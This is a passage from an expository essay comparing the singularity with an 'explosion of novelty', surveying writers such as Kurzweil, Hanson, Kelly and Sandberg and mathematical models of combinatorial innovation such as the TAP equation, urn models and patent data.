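I. J. Good also wrote about an explosion, but he meant growth in one quantity, intelligence, with each gain leading to further gains. The number of different kinds of things could rise or fall as a result. An enormous intelligence explosion could produce Bostrom's imaginary superintelligence that turns all matter into park benches, leaving almost nothing else in the universe. The Cambrian explosion, which began about 540 million years ago, produced most of the major groups of animals without producing any very intelligent ones.

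In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012) distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. If a society of simulated minds started running a million times faster, outsiders would see progress explode, but the inhabitants would see it continue at its normal pace because everything around them had sped up too. Hutter thinks that people who had not sped up would soon be unable to perceive an intelligence explosion at all, and he asks in what sense one would have happened. He also writes of a "technological explosion" big enough to deserve the name singularity, so he doesn't treat "explosion" and "singularity" as opposites.

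### Who first opposed the two images?

The phrase "explosion of novelty" has no known single originator. Early critics of the word "singularity" mostly objected that it suggests something becoming infinite. Peter McCluskey, who took part in Hanson's 1998 debate, proposed "the transcendence" instead, and Vinge agreed that the hint of infinity was probably the word's greatest weakness. The web page *The Singularity is Nonsense* makes a similar complaint. But people can reject the idea of infinity and still expect a single transition.

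The novelist David Brin came closer in the same debate when he wrote that a singularity can't happen if all the forces in society are centrifugal, because a civilisation that distrusts even its best institutions might fly apart first. He also disliked the idea, associated with the French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, that everybody will eventually merge into one almost godlike being. But Brin saw outward forces as an obstacle to the singularity, not as a better description of it.

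The chemist Lee Cronin and the physicist Sara Walker work together on a theory of how complex objects come to exist. In *Transcript for Lee Cronin*, an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Cronin defines novelty as a new configuration that the past does not predict, and says that the future is bigger than the past. Walker, in her own interview on the podcast, presents the technosphere, or all of Earth's technology, as a new phase of life. Both are discussing the origin and growth of complexity, not the singularity.

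The closest match is *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), in which Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argue that the singularity as people usually imagine it, a single titanic mind, is "almost certainly wrong", and that the next intelligence explosion will be plural and social. They have also used the title *The Singularity Will Not Be Singular*. But they took the word "explosion" from Good's tradition and gave it a new meaning, and several people had already made parts of their argument without using either image.

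### One mind or many?

Evans and colleagues think that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation rather than better individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups got larger. Language let knowledge build up across generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy then allowed institutions to coordinate over longer periods than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the whole system did for the economy. On this view, AI models continue this sequence because they learn from the accumulated record of human communication. Evans and colleagues expect billions of people and many more AI agents to work together in changing groups, with intelligence growing "like a city".

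They also cite their own study of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models that write out their working before they answer. The study found that this working resembles a debate between viewpoints that question and correct each other, and that the debate explains why the models do better on hard problems. Other models began to reason this way when researchers rewarded them only for accuracy. This is odd evidence for a plural future, because the whole debate takes place inside one model, and a model that can debate itself makes other minds less necessary.

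The historical argument is better, but a society of many minds doesn't have to contain many *kinds* of mind. Evans and colleagues describe agents that copy themselves, divide up a task and recombine the results. A society made up of a billion copies of one agent would have hardly any variety, and all of them might make the same mistakes.

Evans and colleagues conclude that policies to prevent a single dominant mind target something that may never exist. They would instead build institutions for people and AI agents, such as government AI systems that audit a company's hiring algorithm. They also write that no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself. That is sensible advice, but there would be little need for it if intelligence could not concentrate.

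Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, had proposed his own replacement for the singularity, "Multiplicity," about ten years earlier. He uses the term for diverse groups of people and machines that solve problems together, and he stresses that Multiplicity already exists. Search engines and recommendation systems, for example, combine algorithms with the choices of millions of users. He also cites the standard machine learning result that a varied set of models often does better than any one of them.

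Suppose three models each answer 80% of questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote among them is right about 90% of the time. If the three are copies, they always vote the same way, and the vote is right only 80% of the time. So there can be a practical reason to keep different kinds of mind, even for someone who cares only about results. This argument doesn't mean that the number of kinds will explode, and Goldberg's Multiplicity doesn't require that.

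Kevin Kelly wrote on The Technium that the singularity is "not the best explanation" for the transformation now under way. He objects to treating intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of Agüera y Arcas's book *What Is Intelligence?*, sets out the usual story, in which AI is first inferior to people, then briefly equal, then superior. Kelly instead pictures a space with many dimensions, where some minds combine many modes of thinking and others are simple but extreme, far off in one corner. Minds of the second kind have no obvious place in the three-stage story.

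How much this matters depends on how strongly different abilities are correlated. If minds had ten abilities that varied independently, the chance that one of two randomly chosen minds would beat the other at all ten would be about 1 in 500. But AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is why Epoch could usefully combine their scores into an index. A mind could also be better than people in every dimension, however many there are. Kelly gives a good reason to expect minds with different strengths, but no reason to think superintelligence is impossible.

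### Would competition leave room for variety?

Robin Hanson accepted in 1998 that a wider variety of minds would probably begin to appear within a century, including people who had copied themselves into computers and sped themselves up. He saw the usual "fog of possibilities" ahead rather than a sharp horizon.

But in *The Age of Em* (2016), which works out the economics of a world of copied human minds, Hanson expects most of them to be copies of fewer than about a thousand people. Employers would want the best worker for each job and could run as many copies of her as they could afford. The number of minds would explode, but with far less variety in the people they came from. Copies would become different as they had different experiences, so some variety would remain, but Hanson's two forecasts show that the number of possible minds is a poor guide to how many kinds will exist.

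Viktoras Veitas and David Weinbaum expect the opposite. In *A World of Views* (2014), they imagine a society of people, machines, organisations and perhaps augmented apes and dolphins, each with its own outlook. These agents could swap parts of their outlooks and would form temporary coalitions in place of nation states.

The two treat this as the continuation of a process that began when our ancestors started making tools about 2.5 million years ago. They prefer "intelligence expansion" to Good's "explosion" because it covers slow growth as well as bursts. They attribute the expansion to a feedback loop in which people who understand their surroundings better can change them more, and the changed surroundings create new problems that take more understanding to solve. Farming, for example, let people settle down, and then they had to work out how to store goods, manage waste and trade with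 strangers.

Veitas and Weinbaum expect variety to flourish because technology will bring abundance. Once nobody has to compete to survive, they argue, values and curiosity will shape how agents develop. Their argument depends heavily on abundance lasting. Hutter expects free agents in a virtual world to keep competing for computing resources, which would produce more and more intelligent agents until the society might consist of maximally intelligent individuals. If copying an agent takes few resources, a population can grow until it has used up whatever was abundant. Competition doesn't always destroy variety, since species in a forest compete and still specialise. But it does when one design is best at nearly everything, and whether such a design exists is the question Kelly raised about dimensions.

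### Groups that drift apart

In the 1998 debate, Anders Sandberg argued that if inventors produced new technology faster than knowledge of it could spread, groups of people would become more unequal. Those who get a useful technology early are better placed to get the next one early too.

Suppose knowledge always takes ten years to reach the followers. If the leaders' capabilities double every ten years, the leaders are always twice as capable as the followers. If the doubling time falls to five years, they become four times as capable, and at two years, 32 times. With a constant doubling time, the absolute gap grows exponentially but the ratio stays the same. The ratio grows only if the doubling time shortens or knowledge takes longer to spread.

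Sandberg then listed the forces that close the gap. Scientists publish their results, so people who contributed nothing can still use them. Trade also helps, because even an advanced group gains by specialising and buying from a less advanced one. Someone who sells knowledge also still has it. Swedes nicknamed the mobile phone the "yuppie's teddy bear" in the 1980s, when hardly anyone but the rich had one. By 1998 a sizeable share of them owned one, and it was no longer a status symbol.

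Sandberg also doubted that a small group could get far ahead of everyone else in all fields at once. As knowledge grows, a project needs specialists from more fields, so the group has to grow too. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing indefinitely lies somewhere between the population of a small nation and the whole world economy. His example was nuclear weapons, a supposedly dominant technology whose first owner could not stop others from developing it. He didn't claim to know which forces would prove stronger.

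Vinge answered that geography would matter less. He expected new technologies to be so much better and so easy to install that people would adopt them even where they had invested heavily in the old ones. He thought there might still be something like a third world, but scattered through the rich world, "perhaps even city block by city block".

Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about a similar question in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that one AI project might quickly leave the rest of the world far behind. Hanson expected projects to trade and copy each other's improvements, so the world economy would speed up more or less as a whole.

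Sandberg's argument supports the claim that the change has no single date, because different groups could reach the same stage decades apart. It gives much less support to the claim that new kinds of society multiply, since a group going through the same stages ten years later is not a new kind of society. In the extreme case that worried him, where one small group becomes completely dominant, variety would probably fall.

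Cronin thinks atoms can combine in so many ways that life on different planets may follow paths that never overlap enough for communication. One of his examples is taxol, a complicated molecule that yew trees make and that he believes exists nowhere else in the universe. Fridman objects that each kind of life explores new possibilities so quickly that their paths should eventually cross. In the Lex Fridman Podcast transcript, Cronin replies that intelligent beings could notice the same regularities in nature and so have something to talk about, but that this is not guaranteed. People on Earth trade with each other, read each other's papers and copy what works, so their paths should diverge much less than those of two planets.

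### The Cambrian comparison

Gill Pratt, who had recently run a robotics programme for DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked in 2015 whether robotics was about to have its own Cambrian explosion. One theory is that the evolution of vision set off the original explosion, because sight let animals hunt and escape in new ways. Pratt suggested that machine learning, together with robots that share what they learn over a network, might have a similar effect on machines.

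The comparison describes the novelty explosion well because the Cambrian had no central mind and no single animal that every lineage was turning into. But Pratt's second ingredient, shared learning, could also reduce variety. Animals can't send each other what their species has learned, so lineages that separate stay separate, whereas robots that share everything they learn may become more alike.

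The Cambrian explosion also came to an end. Evolution has since produced millions of species but hardly any new basic body plans. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that the variety of body plans had shrunk since the Cambrian. Other palaeontologists later measured arthropods, the group that includes insects and crabs, and found that Cambrian arthropods were about as varied as living ones. The number of kinds depends heavily on whether one counts species or body plans, and the same problem arises with machines.

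### A faster world with no break in it

Max More's "Surge" is often listed among the alternatives to the singularity, but More disputed only the singularity's speed. He had no doubt that AI would reach human level, and he accepted that superintelligence would make it easier to build still better minds. But he doubted that each step would follow within days or weeks. He argued that human-level AI would not by itself bring rapid progress, since cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and haven't yet found a way to raise it. He thought large improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

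More also distinguished the arrival of superintelligence from its effects. Even if superintelligence appeared suddenly, he expected its effects to be continuous. How fast the world changed would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed everyone else. He thought the most likely route was closer integration of people and machines, which could spread quickly to many people.

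Max More expects a surge that gives the world time to adapt, not a sudden break, so like the other critics, he thinks no single date will divide history in two. But a surge does not require more kinds of mind. It could carry the whole world in one direction, only more slowly than Vinge expected.

### Novelty that ends on a date

Terence McKenna, an American writer best known for promoting psychedelic drugs, developed a theory in the 1970s that the universe tends to produce more novelty over time, up to a fixed end date. By novelty he meant complexity and connections between things. He drew a graph of its ups and downs, the "timewave", from the order of the 64 hexagrams in the *I Ching*, an ancient Chinese book of divination. Each hexagram has six lines, for a total of 384. McKenna matched these to 384 days, or about 13 lunar months, and multiplied by 64 to get a cycle of a little over 67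 years.

Dividing by 64 instead gives shorter cycles of 6 days, 135 minutes, about two minutes and so on, all ending at the same moment. Infinitely many cycles fit before that moment, when novelty becomes infinite, so the theory has a true mathematical singularity, like a hyperbola and unlike Kurzweil's curve. McKenna first put the date in mid-November 2012, one 67-year cycle after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, and later moved it to 21 December to match the end of a cycle in the Maya calendar. He died in 2000, and the event he predicted did not happen in 2012.

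Scientists regard the theory as pseudoscience. There is no reason why the order of the hexagrams should track history, and McKenna chose the end date by lining up his graph with events he considered important. In 1996 the mathematician Matthew Watkins showed that one step in constructing the graph was arbitrary. The failure of McKenna's prediction for 2012 is therefore not evidence against Kurzweil or anyone else who expects novelty to grow.

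McKenna is useful here only because he shows that someone can believe both that novelty is accelerating and that everything is heading for one moment. He could combine these views partly because he counted connections as novelty. If everything became connected to everything else, novelty in his sense would be very high, but the world might be more uniform. Anyone who says that novelty is exploding needs to specify whether things are becoming more different or more closely linked.

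### What Kurzweil and his rivals still disagree about

Kurzweil would accept much of the rival picture. He writes in *The Singularity Is Near* that exponential growth starts almost imperceptibly and then explodes. He also thinks the new options that keep evolution going lead to further diversity. He expects people to try out different bodies and personalities in virtual reality, and intelligence to spread from Earth into the rest of the universe in the last of his six epochs.

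Kurzweil, however, measures a single quantity. His forecasts for 2045, including the one he gives in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*, are multiples of present intelligence, and they leave open how many kinds of person or machine there will be. The New Republic's *The Prophet*, a review of his 2024 book, calls his singularity "somewhat hard to pin down by design", which also makes it hard to say exactly what its critics deny.

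| Writer | What multiplies or grows | Is there a single date? |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Intelligence, with variety alongside it | Yes, 2045 |
| McKenna | Novelty, including connections | Yes, 2012 |
| Hanson in 1998 | Kinds of mind | No |
| Kelly | Kinds of mind | No |
| Evans and colleagues | Interacting minds, human and artificial | No |
| Sandberg | Possibly the gaps between groups | No |
| More | The pace of progress | No |

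Kurzweil and his critics both expect growing variety, but they disagree about setting a date for the Singularity. He can give one because he thinks the growth of machine intelligence sets the pace for nearly everything else. If he is right, medicine, manufacturing and daily life should all change at about the same time. But if medicine has to wait for clinical trials, manufacturing for new factories and law for legislatures, they would change decades apart even if AI sped up all three.

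Some of the remaining disagreement is about whether to look at underlying methods or at what they produce. All known life uses much the same genetic code, yet there are millions of species. Similarly, the 26 letters of English can be used to write an unlimited number of books. Kurzweil expects one field after another to turn into information technology, so their methods would converge even as their products multiply. A critic who counts products and an admirer who looks at methods could therefore both describe the same world correctly.

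Who will control the new minds, and how different those minds will be, are open questions. Easy copying favours a few successful designs, while the gains from combining different designs favour variety, and neither side of the debate has shown which effect will be stronger. Alexander Chislenko thought in 1998 that the answer depended partly on what people chose to build. He hoped for a free market of minds with different goals, and feared that a fragile collective mind would emerge instead. He didn't expect such a market to develop on its own, so he called for research on game theory, contracts, secure communication and systems of many independent agents.

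## Can the growth of novelty be modelled?

Several groups have tried to model how the number of different things in the world grows, and most of them start from the observation that people make new things by combining old ones. The aeroplane, for example, combined a glider with an internal combustion engine. Stuart Kauffman calls everything one such step away from what already exists the *adjacent possible*. ProSocial World (2025) points out that hundreds of thousands of years ago, axes with handles were in the adjacent possible but trains were not. Each invention takes one thing out of the adjacent possible and brings others in, as the steam engine did with locomotives.

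The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of things. Ten things can form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more. Twenty things can form 190 pairs and over a million groups. If a small but constant share of these combinations is useful, inventions should come slowly while there is little to combine and very fast later.

Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, estimate that our ancestors had about a dozen kinds of stone tool 2.6 million years ago and several hundred by the late Stone Age. Mesopotamia had perhaps thousands of kinds of tool 5,000 years ago, and the world now has billions. These figures are guesses, and the last depends heavily on what counts as a different tool.

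### The TAP equation

Kauffman and several co-authors put the idea into the TAP equation, which takes its name from the theory of the adjacent possible. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, use this form:

*M*(*t* + 1) = *M*(*t*) × (1 − *m*) + Σ *a*ᵢ × C(*M*(*t*), *i*)

- *M*(*t*) is the number of different things at step *t*.
- *m* is the share of them that disappears at each step, through extinction or obsolescence.
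- *i* is the number of things that go into a combination. The sum Σ runs from *i* = 2 up to *M*(*t*).
- C(*M*(*t*), *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things out of *M*(*t*).
- *a*ᵢ is the share of those combinations that produce something new in one step. It gets smaller as *i* rises, because it is harder to make many things work together.

Suppose there are ten things and none disappear. At each step, one pair in a hundred and one group of three in a thousand produce a new thing, and larger groups produce none. In the first step, the 45 pairs add 0.45 of a new thing and the 120 groups of three add 0.12, so *M* rises from 10 to 10.57. Some versions of the equation start the sum at *i* = 1 to include improvements to a single thing.

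At the other extreme, Cortês and colleagues assume that every combination succeeds. Starting from two things, the total grows to 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10³⁸. The next total is far larger than the number of particles in the observable universe.

### An explosion from pairs alone

The equation can explode even if people combine only two things at a time. Let one pair in a hundred succeed at each step and nothing disappear. There are about *M*²/2 pairs when *M* is large, so *M* grows by about 0.005 × *M*² per step. If time runs continuously, this becomes

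d*M*/d*t* = 0.005 × *M*²

and starting from ten things, the solution is

*M* = 10 / (1 − 0.05*t*)

This is hyperbolic growth. The first doubling takes ten steps, the next takes five, and *M* becomes infinite at *t* = 20. The table compares this growth with the same rule applied one whole step at a time.

| Step | Things, continuous time | Things, whole steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 13 | 13 |
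| 10 | 20 | 19 |
| 15 | 40 | 33 |
| 19 | 200 | 71 |
| 20 | Infinite | 96 |
| 25 | No value | 21,000 |
| 30 | No value | About 10⁶⁷ |

When time advances in whole steps, *M* is finite at every date, because each step adds a finite number of things. *M* is still below one hundred at step 20, but it explodes shortly afterwards.

Researchers disagree about which version to trust. Cortês and colleagues regard the finite values as a side effect of cutting time into steps. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, argue instead that real systems are discrete and that the infinity comes from treating them as continuous. The answer depends on whether some fixed time must pass after an invention before anyone can use it. If so, the stepwise version is more realistic. The difference has little practical importance, though, because both versions must fail at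 about the same time. By step 31, even the stepwise version has more things than the universe has particles.

### How long does the quiet period last?

Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman replaced the fixed equation with a random process in which new things appear one at a time. They proved that if nothing ever disappears, the number of things is certain to become infinite in a finite time, because the waits between new things shrink so quickly. The model therefore needs a minimum delay between inventions to prevent a singularity, since counting in whole things is not enough.

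The paper's main example starts with ten things, and a group of *i* things produces a new one at a rate of 0.01 to the power *i*. The average time to the explosion is 241.73 units. By the paper's formula, going from ten things to a hundred takes about 195 of those units on average, and going from a hundred to infinity takes only another 47.

They give a standard deviation of 12.26, close to the spread they saw in ten simulated runs. That figure seems to be a mistake, because their variance formula gives about 28. Even a forecaster who knew every parameter exactly could therefore be wrong about the date by 50 units or more.

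When things can also disappear, the process either explodes or dies out. Steel and colleagues ran ten simulations in which each thing had a 1% chance of disappearing per step, so that losses nearly matched inventions at the start. Seven runs exploded and three died out. Until a run reached about a hundred things, it could still explode or die out.

Cortês and colleagues found that losses barely delay the explosion unless they are almost large enough to prevent it. In one of their examples, which starts with two things, the number of things explodes after 85 steps if nothing disappears. Losing 0.1% of things per step delays the explosion to step 94, and losing 0.4% delays it to step 167. At 0.5%, losses balance inventions, and above that everything eventually disappears. Growth therefore depends on whether feedback exceeds a threshold, as the spread of an epidemic does.

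Their most important result for forecasting comes from a version in which people mostly improve single things and rarely combine them. Improvements add 1% per step, and a given combination succeeds once in a million tries. The number of things grows almost perfectly exponentially for about 210 steps, then explodes without any earlier sign in the curve. Kevin Kelly was right that an exponential contains no special date, but a steady exponential in the data doesn't rule out a second, faster process that is still too weak to notice.

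### A novelty explosion with its own singularity

The simplest model of a novelty explosion has a mathematical singularity, while Kurzweil's curve for computing does not. Kauffman accepts this. His paper *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems* (2022) states that the TAP process "has a pole", meaning a point where a formula goes to infinity. So nobody can choose between the two pictures by asking whether the equation contains such a point.

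The model also gives a single date for the explosion, while writers who expect change to branch outward usually deny that there is one. The date is single because the model assumes that anything can combine with anything else. Suppose the ten things in the pairs example belong to two groups of people who never share inventions, one starting with six things and the other with four. The explosion comes at about step 33 for the first group and step 50 for the second, but it would come at step 20 for both if they shared. So if groups drift apart, each has its own date, and all of those dates are later than the shared one.

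Singularity dates calculated from real data are unreliable because history does not follow a perfect hyperbola, so observers at different times get different dates. According to Bellina and colleagues, Charlemagne, using population data up to the year 800, would have predicted a singularity about 300 years ahead, and Napoleon would have predicted one about 30 years ahead. The formula that gave Heinz von Foerster his 2026 date also implies that the first human lived nearly 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

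Bellina and colleagues derive a similar hyperbola, this time for the rate at which the milestones on Theodore Modis's list arrive. On the fitted curve, that rate becomes infinite in 2029. They warn against using the model for long-term prediction, and the fit is subject to all the problems with how Modis's sources chose their events. Still, the fit shows that combining existing things is one mechanism that could produce such a pattern.

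Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, had already used an early version of the equation to explain the Industrial Revolution. They think historians have looked too hard for special causes, such as English institutions or Protestant attitudes to work. In their model, people tinker in the same way for at least 200,000 years, a takeoff is certain eventually, and it is largely an accident that it happened in England around 1800. They allowed combinations of up to four goods, assumed that output rises in proportion to the number of goods, and chose parameters that reproduced world output since AD 1 reasonably well.

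The fit is less impressive than it looks because the simulations start with only 50 or 88 distinct goods in AD 1, yet Kauffman, who co-wrote this paper, also co-wrote the estimate of thousands of tools in Mesopotamia three millennia earlier. The model reproduces the shape of the output curve without a realistic count of goods. Steel and colleagues acknowledge that a different model could produce the same shape if outside changes, such as mass production and better transport, raised the rate of invention over a century or two.

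### Too many ideas to try

In *Recombinant growth*, Weitzman (1998) modelled new ideas as crosses between old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. He concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is our ability to turn an abundance of possible ideas into usable ones, rather than to generate them.

If a country can test 1,000 combinations a year and one in a hundred works, it gains ten new things a year whether it has a thousand untried combinations or a trillion. The TAP equation has no such limit, because in it people can test a fixed share of all combinations, however many there are. In the pairs example, ten things give people 45 pairs to test, and 10,000 things give them about 50 million. Once people are testing as many combinations as they can, the number of inventions per year grows only as fast as their capacity to test. Cortês and colleagues suggest adding a limit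 based on the number of inventors, but leave it for future work.

If new inventions also made testing faster, the limit would loosen and an explosion would again be possible. Whether one happened would no longer depend on the number of combinations, but on how much each invention added to testing capacity.

Many combinations are useless. Cortês and colleagues note that a dog's descendants do not acquire the genome of a coffee bean it chewed. The number of useful combinations still explodes if they remain a constant share of the total. But if the share of useful pairs falls in inverse proportion to the number of things, growth is exponential, with no singularity. If the share falls faster, growth is slower than exponential. The explosion thus depends on how the useful share changes as the number of things grows, which nobody has measured directly. The falling productivity of research counts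 against an explosion.

The economist Charles Jones treats ideas as recipes that differ in quality. A cook who can include or leave out each of ten ingredients has about a thousand possible recipes, and one with twenty ingredients has about a million. If quality follows an exponential distribution, in which very good recipes are rare, the best of a thousand is about 7.5 times as good as the average and the best of a million about 14.4 times. Doubling the ingredients therefore multiplies the number of recipes by about a thousand but makes the best one only about twice as good. Variety can explode without a similar explosion in usefulness.

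Jones's cookbook also shows why the TAP equation explodes. If cooks discover one new ingredient a year, the number of recipes doubles every year, which is only exponential growth. The number becomes infinite on a particular date only if finished dishes become ingredients for other dishes quickly enough. Some inventions do become parts of others, as engines and transistors have, but many do not.

### A black hole of forgotten inventions

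In the TAP equation, a new invention can be combined with anything that hasn't disappeared, however old. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, asked what happens if inventions become less useful as newer ones replace them. They measured an invention's age by the number of inventions that came after it, not in years.

An explosion is still possible if inventions lose their usefulness slowly as newer ones appear. Suppose an invention with 400 successors is half as likely to be part of a new one as an invention with 100 successors. Combining inventions in pairs then gives exponential growth, but combining three at a time gives hyperbolic growth and a singularity. The more parts a typical invention needs, the faster usefulness can fall off without ruling out an explosion.

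If usefulness falls off exponentially, so that very old inventions are practically never used again, there is no singularity. Growth looks hyperbolic at first, when nearly every invention is still recent enough to use. Later, the pool of usable inventions stays the same size, so the total number of inventions grows linearly. For example, if only the latest thousand are usable, there are always about 500,000 pairs to try.

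Solé and colleagues call the growing mass of obsolete inventions a "black hole", because no information from it reaches new inventions. This puts the event horizon in the past, rather than in the future as the usual metaphor does. They also fitted a hyperbola to recent US patents, which gave a singularity in 2027, but their ageing model shows why a curve can follow a hyperbola for decades without ever reaching the singularity.

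### Novelties that become rarer

Other models start from what people do day to day. Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, studied the words in texts, the songs people played online, edits to Wikipedia and the tags people attached to web content. They counted a novelty whenever something appeared for the first time, or in some cases when a particular person first encountered it. In all four data sets, the longer the record grew, the rarer novelties became. This pattern is Heaps' law:

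*D* is proportional to *N*^β, with β below 1

Here *N* is the number of events so far, such as songs played, and *D* is the number of different songs among them. If β is 0.5, a hundred times as many plays include only ten times as many different songs.

Tria and colleagues explain the pattern with an urn of coloured balls. Somebody draws a ball at random, notes its colour, and puts it back with ρ extra balls of the same colour, so familiar things become more likely to turn up again. If the colour has never been drawn before, they also add ν + 1 balls in colours new to the urn, which stand for the possibilities that the novelty opens up. When ν is smaller than ρ, the model produces Heaps' law with β equal to ν/ρ. When ν is larger than ρ, the number of different colours drawn grows in proportion to the number of draws. It can't grow faster, because each draw yields at most one new colour.

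The new balls make a large difference to how fast the number of colours grows. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) describes an older urn model in which one novelty does not lead to another, and the number of colours grows only logarithmically. Tria and colleagues also found direct signs of triggering in the data. Songs by the same artist and Wikipedia pages on related subjects appeared closer together in time than they did after the researchers shuffled the records.

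The adjacent possible can keep expanding while novelties become a smaller share of what happens. The urn model and the TAP equation give different results because they make different assumptions about how many possibilities a new thing opens up. In the urn, each novelty adds the same number, however many came before it. In the TAP equation, a new thing can combine with everything that already exists, so later inventions open up more possibilities than earlier ones. The TAP assumption seems better for machine parts, and the urn assumption for songs. Playing a song for the first time is also much easier than inventing something new to the world, so these data are weak evidence about the pace of invention.

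Heaps' law is also compatible with a rising number of novelties per year, because it relates novelties to the number of events rather than to time. If the total number of song plays doubles every ten years and β is 0.5, the number of different songs played doubles every twenty years. This growth is still exponential, even though each play is less and less likely to be of a new song.

### Can anyone list what is possible?

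All these models count new things without predicting what they will be. Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012), in *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, argue that such prediction is impossible for living things because nobody can list the possibilities in advance.

The argument begins with how physicists make predictions. A physicist first specifies the *phase space*, the set of all states a system could be in. For a pendulum, these are the possible combinations of position and speed. She then writes an equation for how the state changes and uses it with the starting conditions to calculate later states. She can't write the equation until she knows which quantities to put in it.

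In evolution, the quantities that matter change. Longo and colleagues' main example is the swim bladder, a sac of air and water that lets a fish float at a chosen depth. They trace it to the lungs of early fish, some of which took in water. Floating at a chosen depth was a new function that became relevant to survival only once some fish could do it. The swim bladder then made further new functions possible, since a worm or bacterium might evolve to live inside one. Natural selection didn't produce the bladder for the worm's benefit or force any worm to live there. Longo and colleagues call this *enablement*, as opposed to causation.

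They think nobody could name all such new uses of human body parts over the next three million years, because a part has indefinitely many possible uses, these have no natural order, and nobody could tell when the list was complete. So a biologist can't specify the phase space or write the equation. They conclude that no law determines how life evolves, and that "we do not even know what 'can' happen".

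*Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) argues that nobody can list all the uses of a screwdriver or an engine block either, whether alone or with other objects. If that is right, the problem in biology also applies to technology.

This argument goes further than Karl Popper's, which was about knowledge that people don't yet have. Forecasters often deal with ignorance by giving each outcome a probability, but they can't do that for an outcome nobody has thought of. Like Popper's limit, this one doesn't depend on superhuman minds. It applies to next year's inventions, and it would have applied to somebody watching lungfish hundreds of millions of years ago. Faster invention brings things nobody listed sooner, but listing the possibilities doesn't change from easy to impossible on any particular date.

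### Objections to the argument

Physicists also deal with systems whose contents change, since in some theories new particles can appear spontaneously. Longo and colleagues reply that a new electron has the same known properties as every other electron, while a swim bladder introduces a property that nobody had reason to measure before. This answers the objection about electrons, but it also suggests that the argument is weaker wherever new things resemble old ones.

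They admit that evolution is not entirely random. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved similar eyes, with a lens that focuses light on a sensitive surface. Someone who understood optics might have listed such an eye as a possibility before either group evolved one. People also invent things for a purpose, which gives forecasters another clue. The Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky was writing about space stations before Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926.

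The claim that no procedure could list the possibilities is too strong if taken literally. Given unlimited time and paper, a simple program could print every possible English text of up to a thousand words. Its output would include every use of a screwdriver that can be described in that length, along with far more nonsense. People lack a way to pick out the real uses beforehand, which is a problem of search and judgement. This leaves a forecaster nearly as badly off as if no list were possible.

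The argument about set theory is also too strong. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that nobody can list the real numbers either, but mathematicians reason about them successfully because a rule defines which numbers belong. Longo and colleagues make a better case when they point out that physicists also describe infinite spaces through short rules, and that nobody has found a similar rule for biological functions, though someone still might.

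Kauffman argues that no law determines what evolves, but he also helped to develop an equation for how many things there will be. *Biocosmology* (2022), another paper he co-wrote, presents the theory of the adjacent possible as a substitute for the space of possibilities that nobody can specify. His argument and the equation are consistent if the equation predicts only the number of new things and not what they are. But the equation needs a value for the share of combinations that succeed, and if nobody knows what the combinations are for, it is hard to see why that share should stay constant.

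Forecasters can still estimate the chance of seeing something they haven't listed. In 1953 I. J. Good, who later introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, published a method for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind, and credited the basic idea to Alan Turing. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. If a collector has caught 1,000 butterflies, and 50 of them are the only ones of their species in her collection, the chance that the next will belong to a new species is about 5%. She doesn't need to know which species are missing. But the estimate assumes that she keeps collecting in the same meadow, and it becomes less reliable if the mix of butterflies there changes while she works.

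## Is technology becoming more varied or more uniform?

Biologists roughly agree on what a species is, but there is no comparable standard for counting technologies, ideas or stories. Researchers therefore measure their variety in several ways, and the measures can move in opposite directions.

Suppose a town has 100 restaurants serving ten cuisines. The simplest measure is the *number of kinds*, which is ten however the restaurants are divided. But if 91 of them serve pizza and the other nine cuisines have one restaurant each, a visitor will find little variety. The *effective number* of kinds takes this concentration into account:

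effective number = e^(−Σ *p* × ln *p*)

Here *p* is the share of each kind, and the sum runs over all kinds. The effective number is 10 for ten equal shares and 1.6 for the town full of pizza restaurants.

Another measure is the *distance* between kinds. Ten regional Italian cuisines are much more alike than ten cuisines from different continents, even though the number of kinds is the same. To compare texts, researchers use a program that turns each one into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The last measure is the *gap* between leaders and followers, which shows whether people with the newest technology are getting further ahead of everyone else.

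### Two centuries of American patents

The US Patent Office labels every patent with codes for the technologies that make it new. Code 505/160, for example, covers the use of relatively warm superconductors for measuring and testing. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) treated the codes as building blocks and each distinct set of codes as a combination. If one patent has code A and two others have both A and B, there are three patents, two building blocks and two combinations.

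Youn and colleagues applied this to patents from 1790 to 2010. Until about 1870, the numbers of patents, codes and combinations grew exponentially together. New codes then became much rarer. Youn and colleagues put the number of codes at about 150,000 by the late nineteenth century, and it had reached only about 161,000 when they wrote. But throughout the two centuries, every hundred new patents introduced about sixty combinations that no earlier patent had used. In terms of Heaps' law, β is about 1 for combinations and far below 1 for codes.

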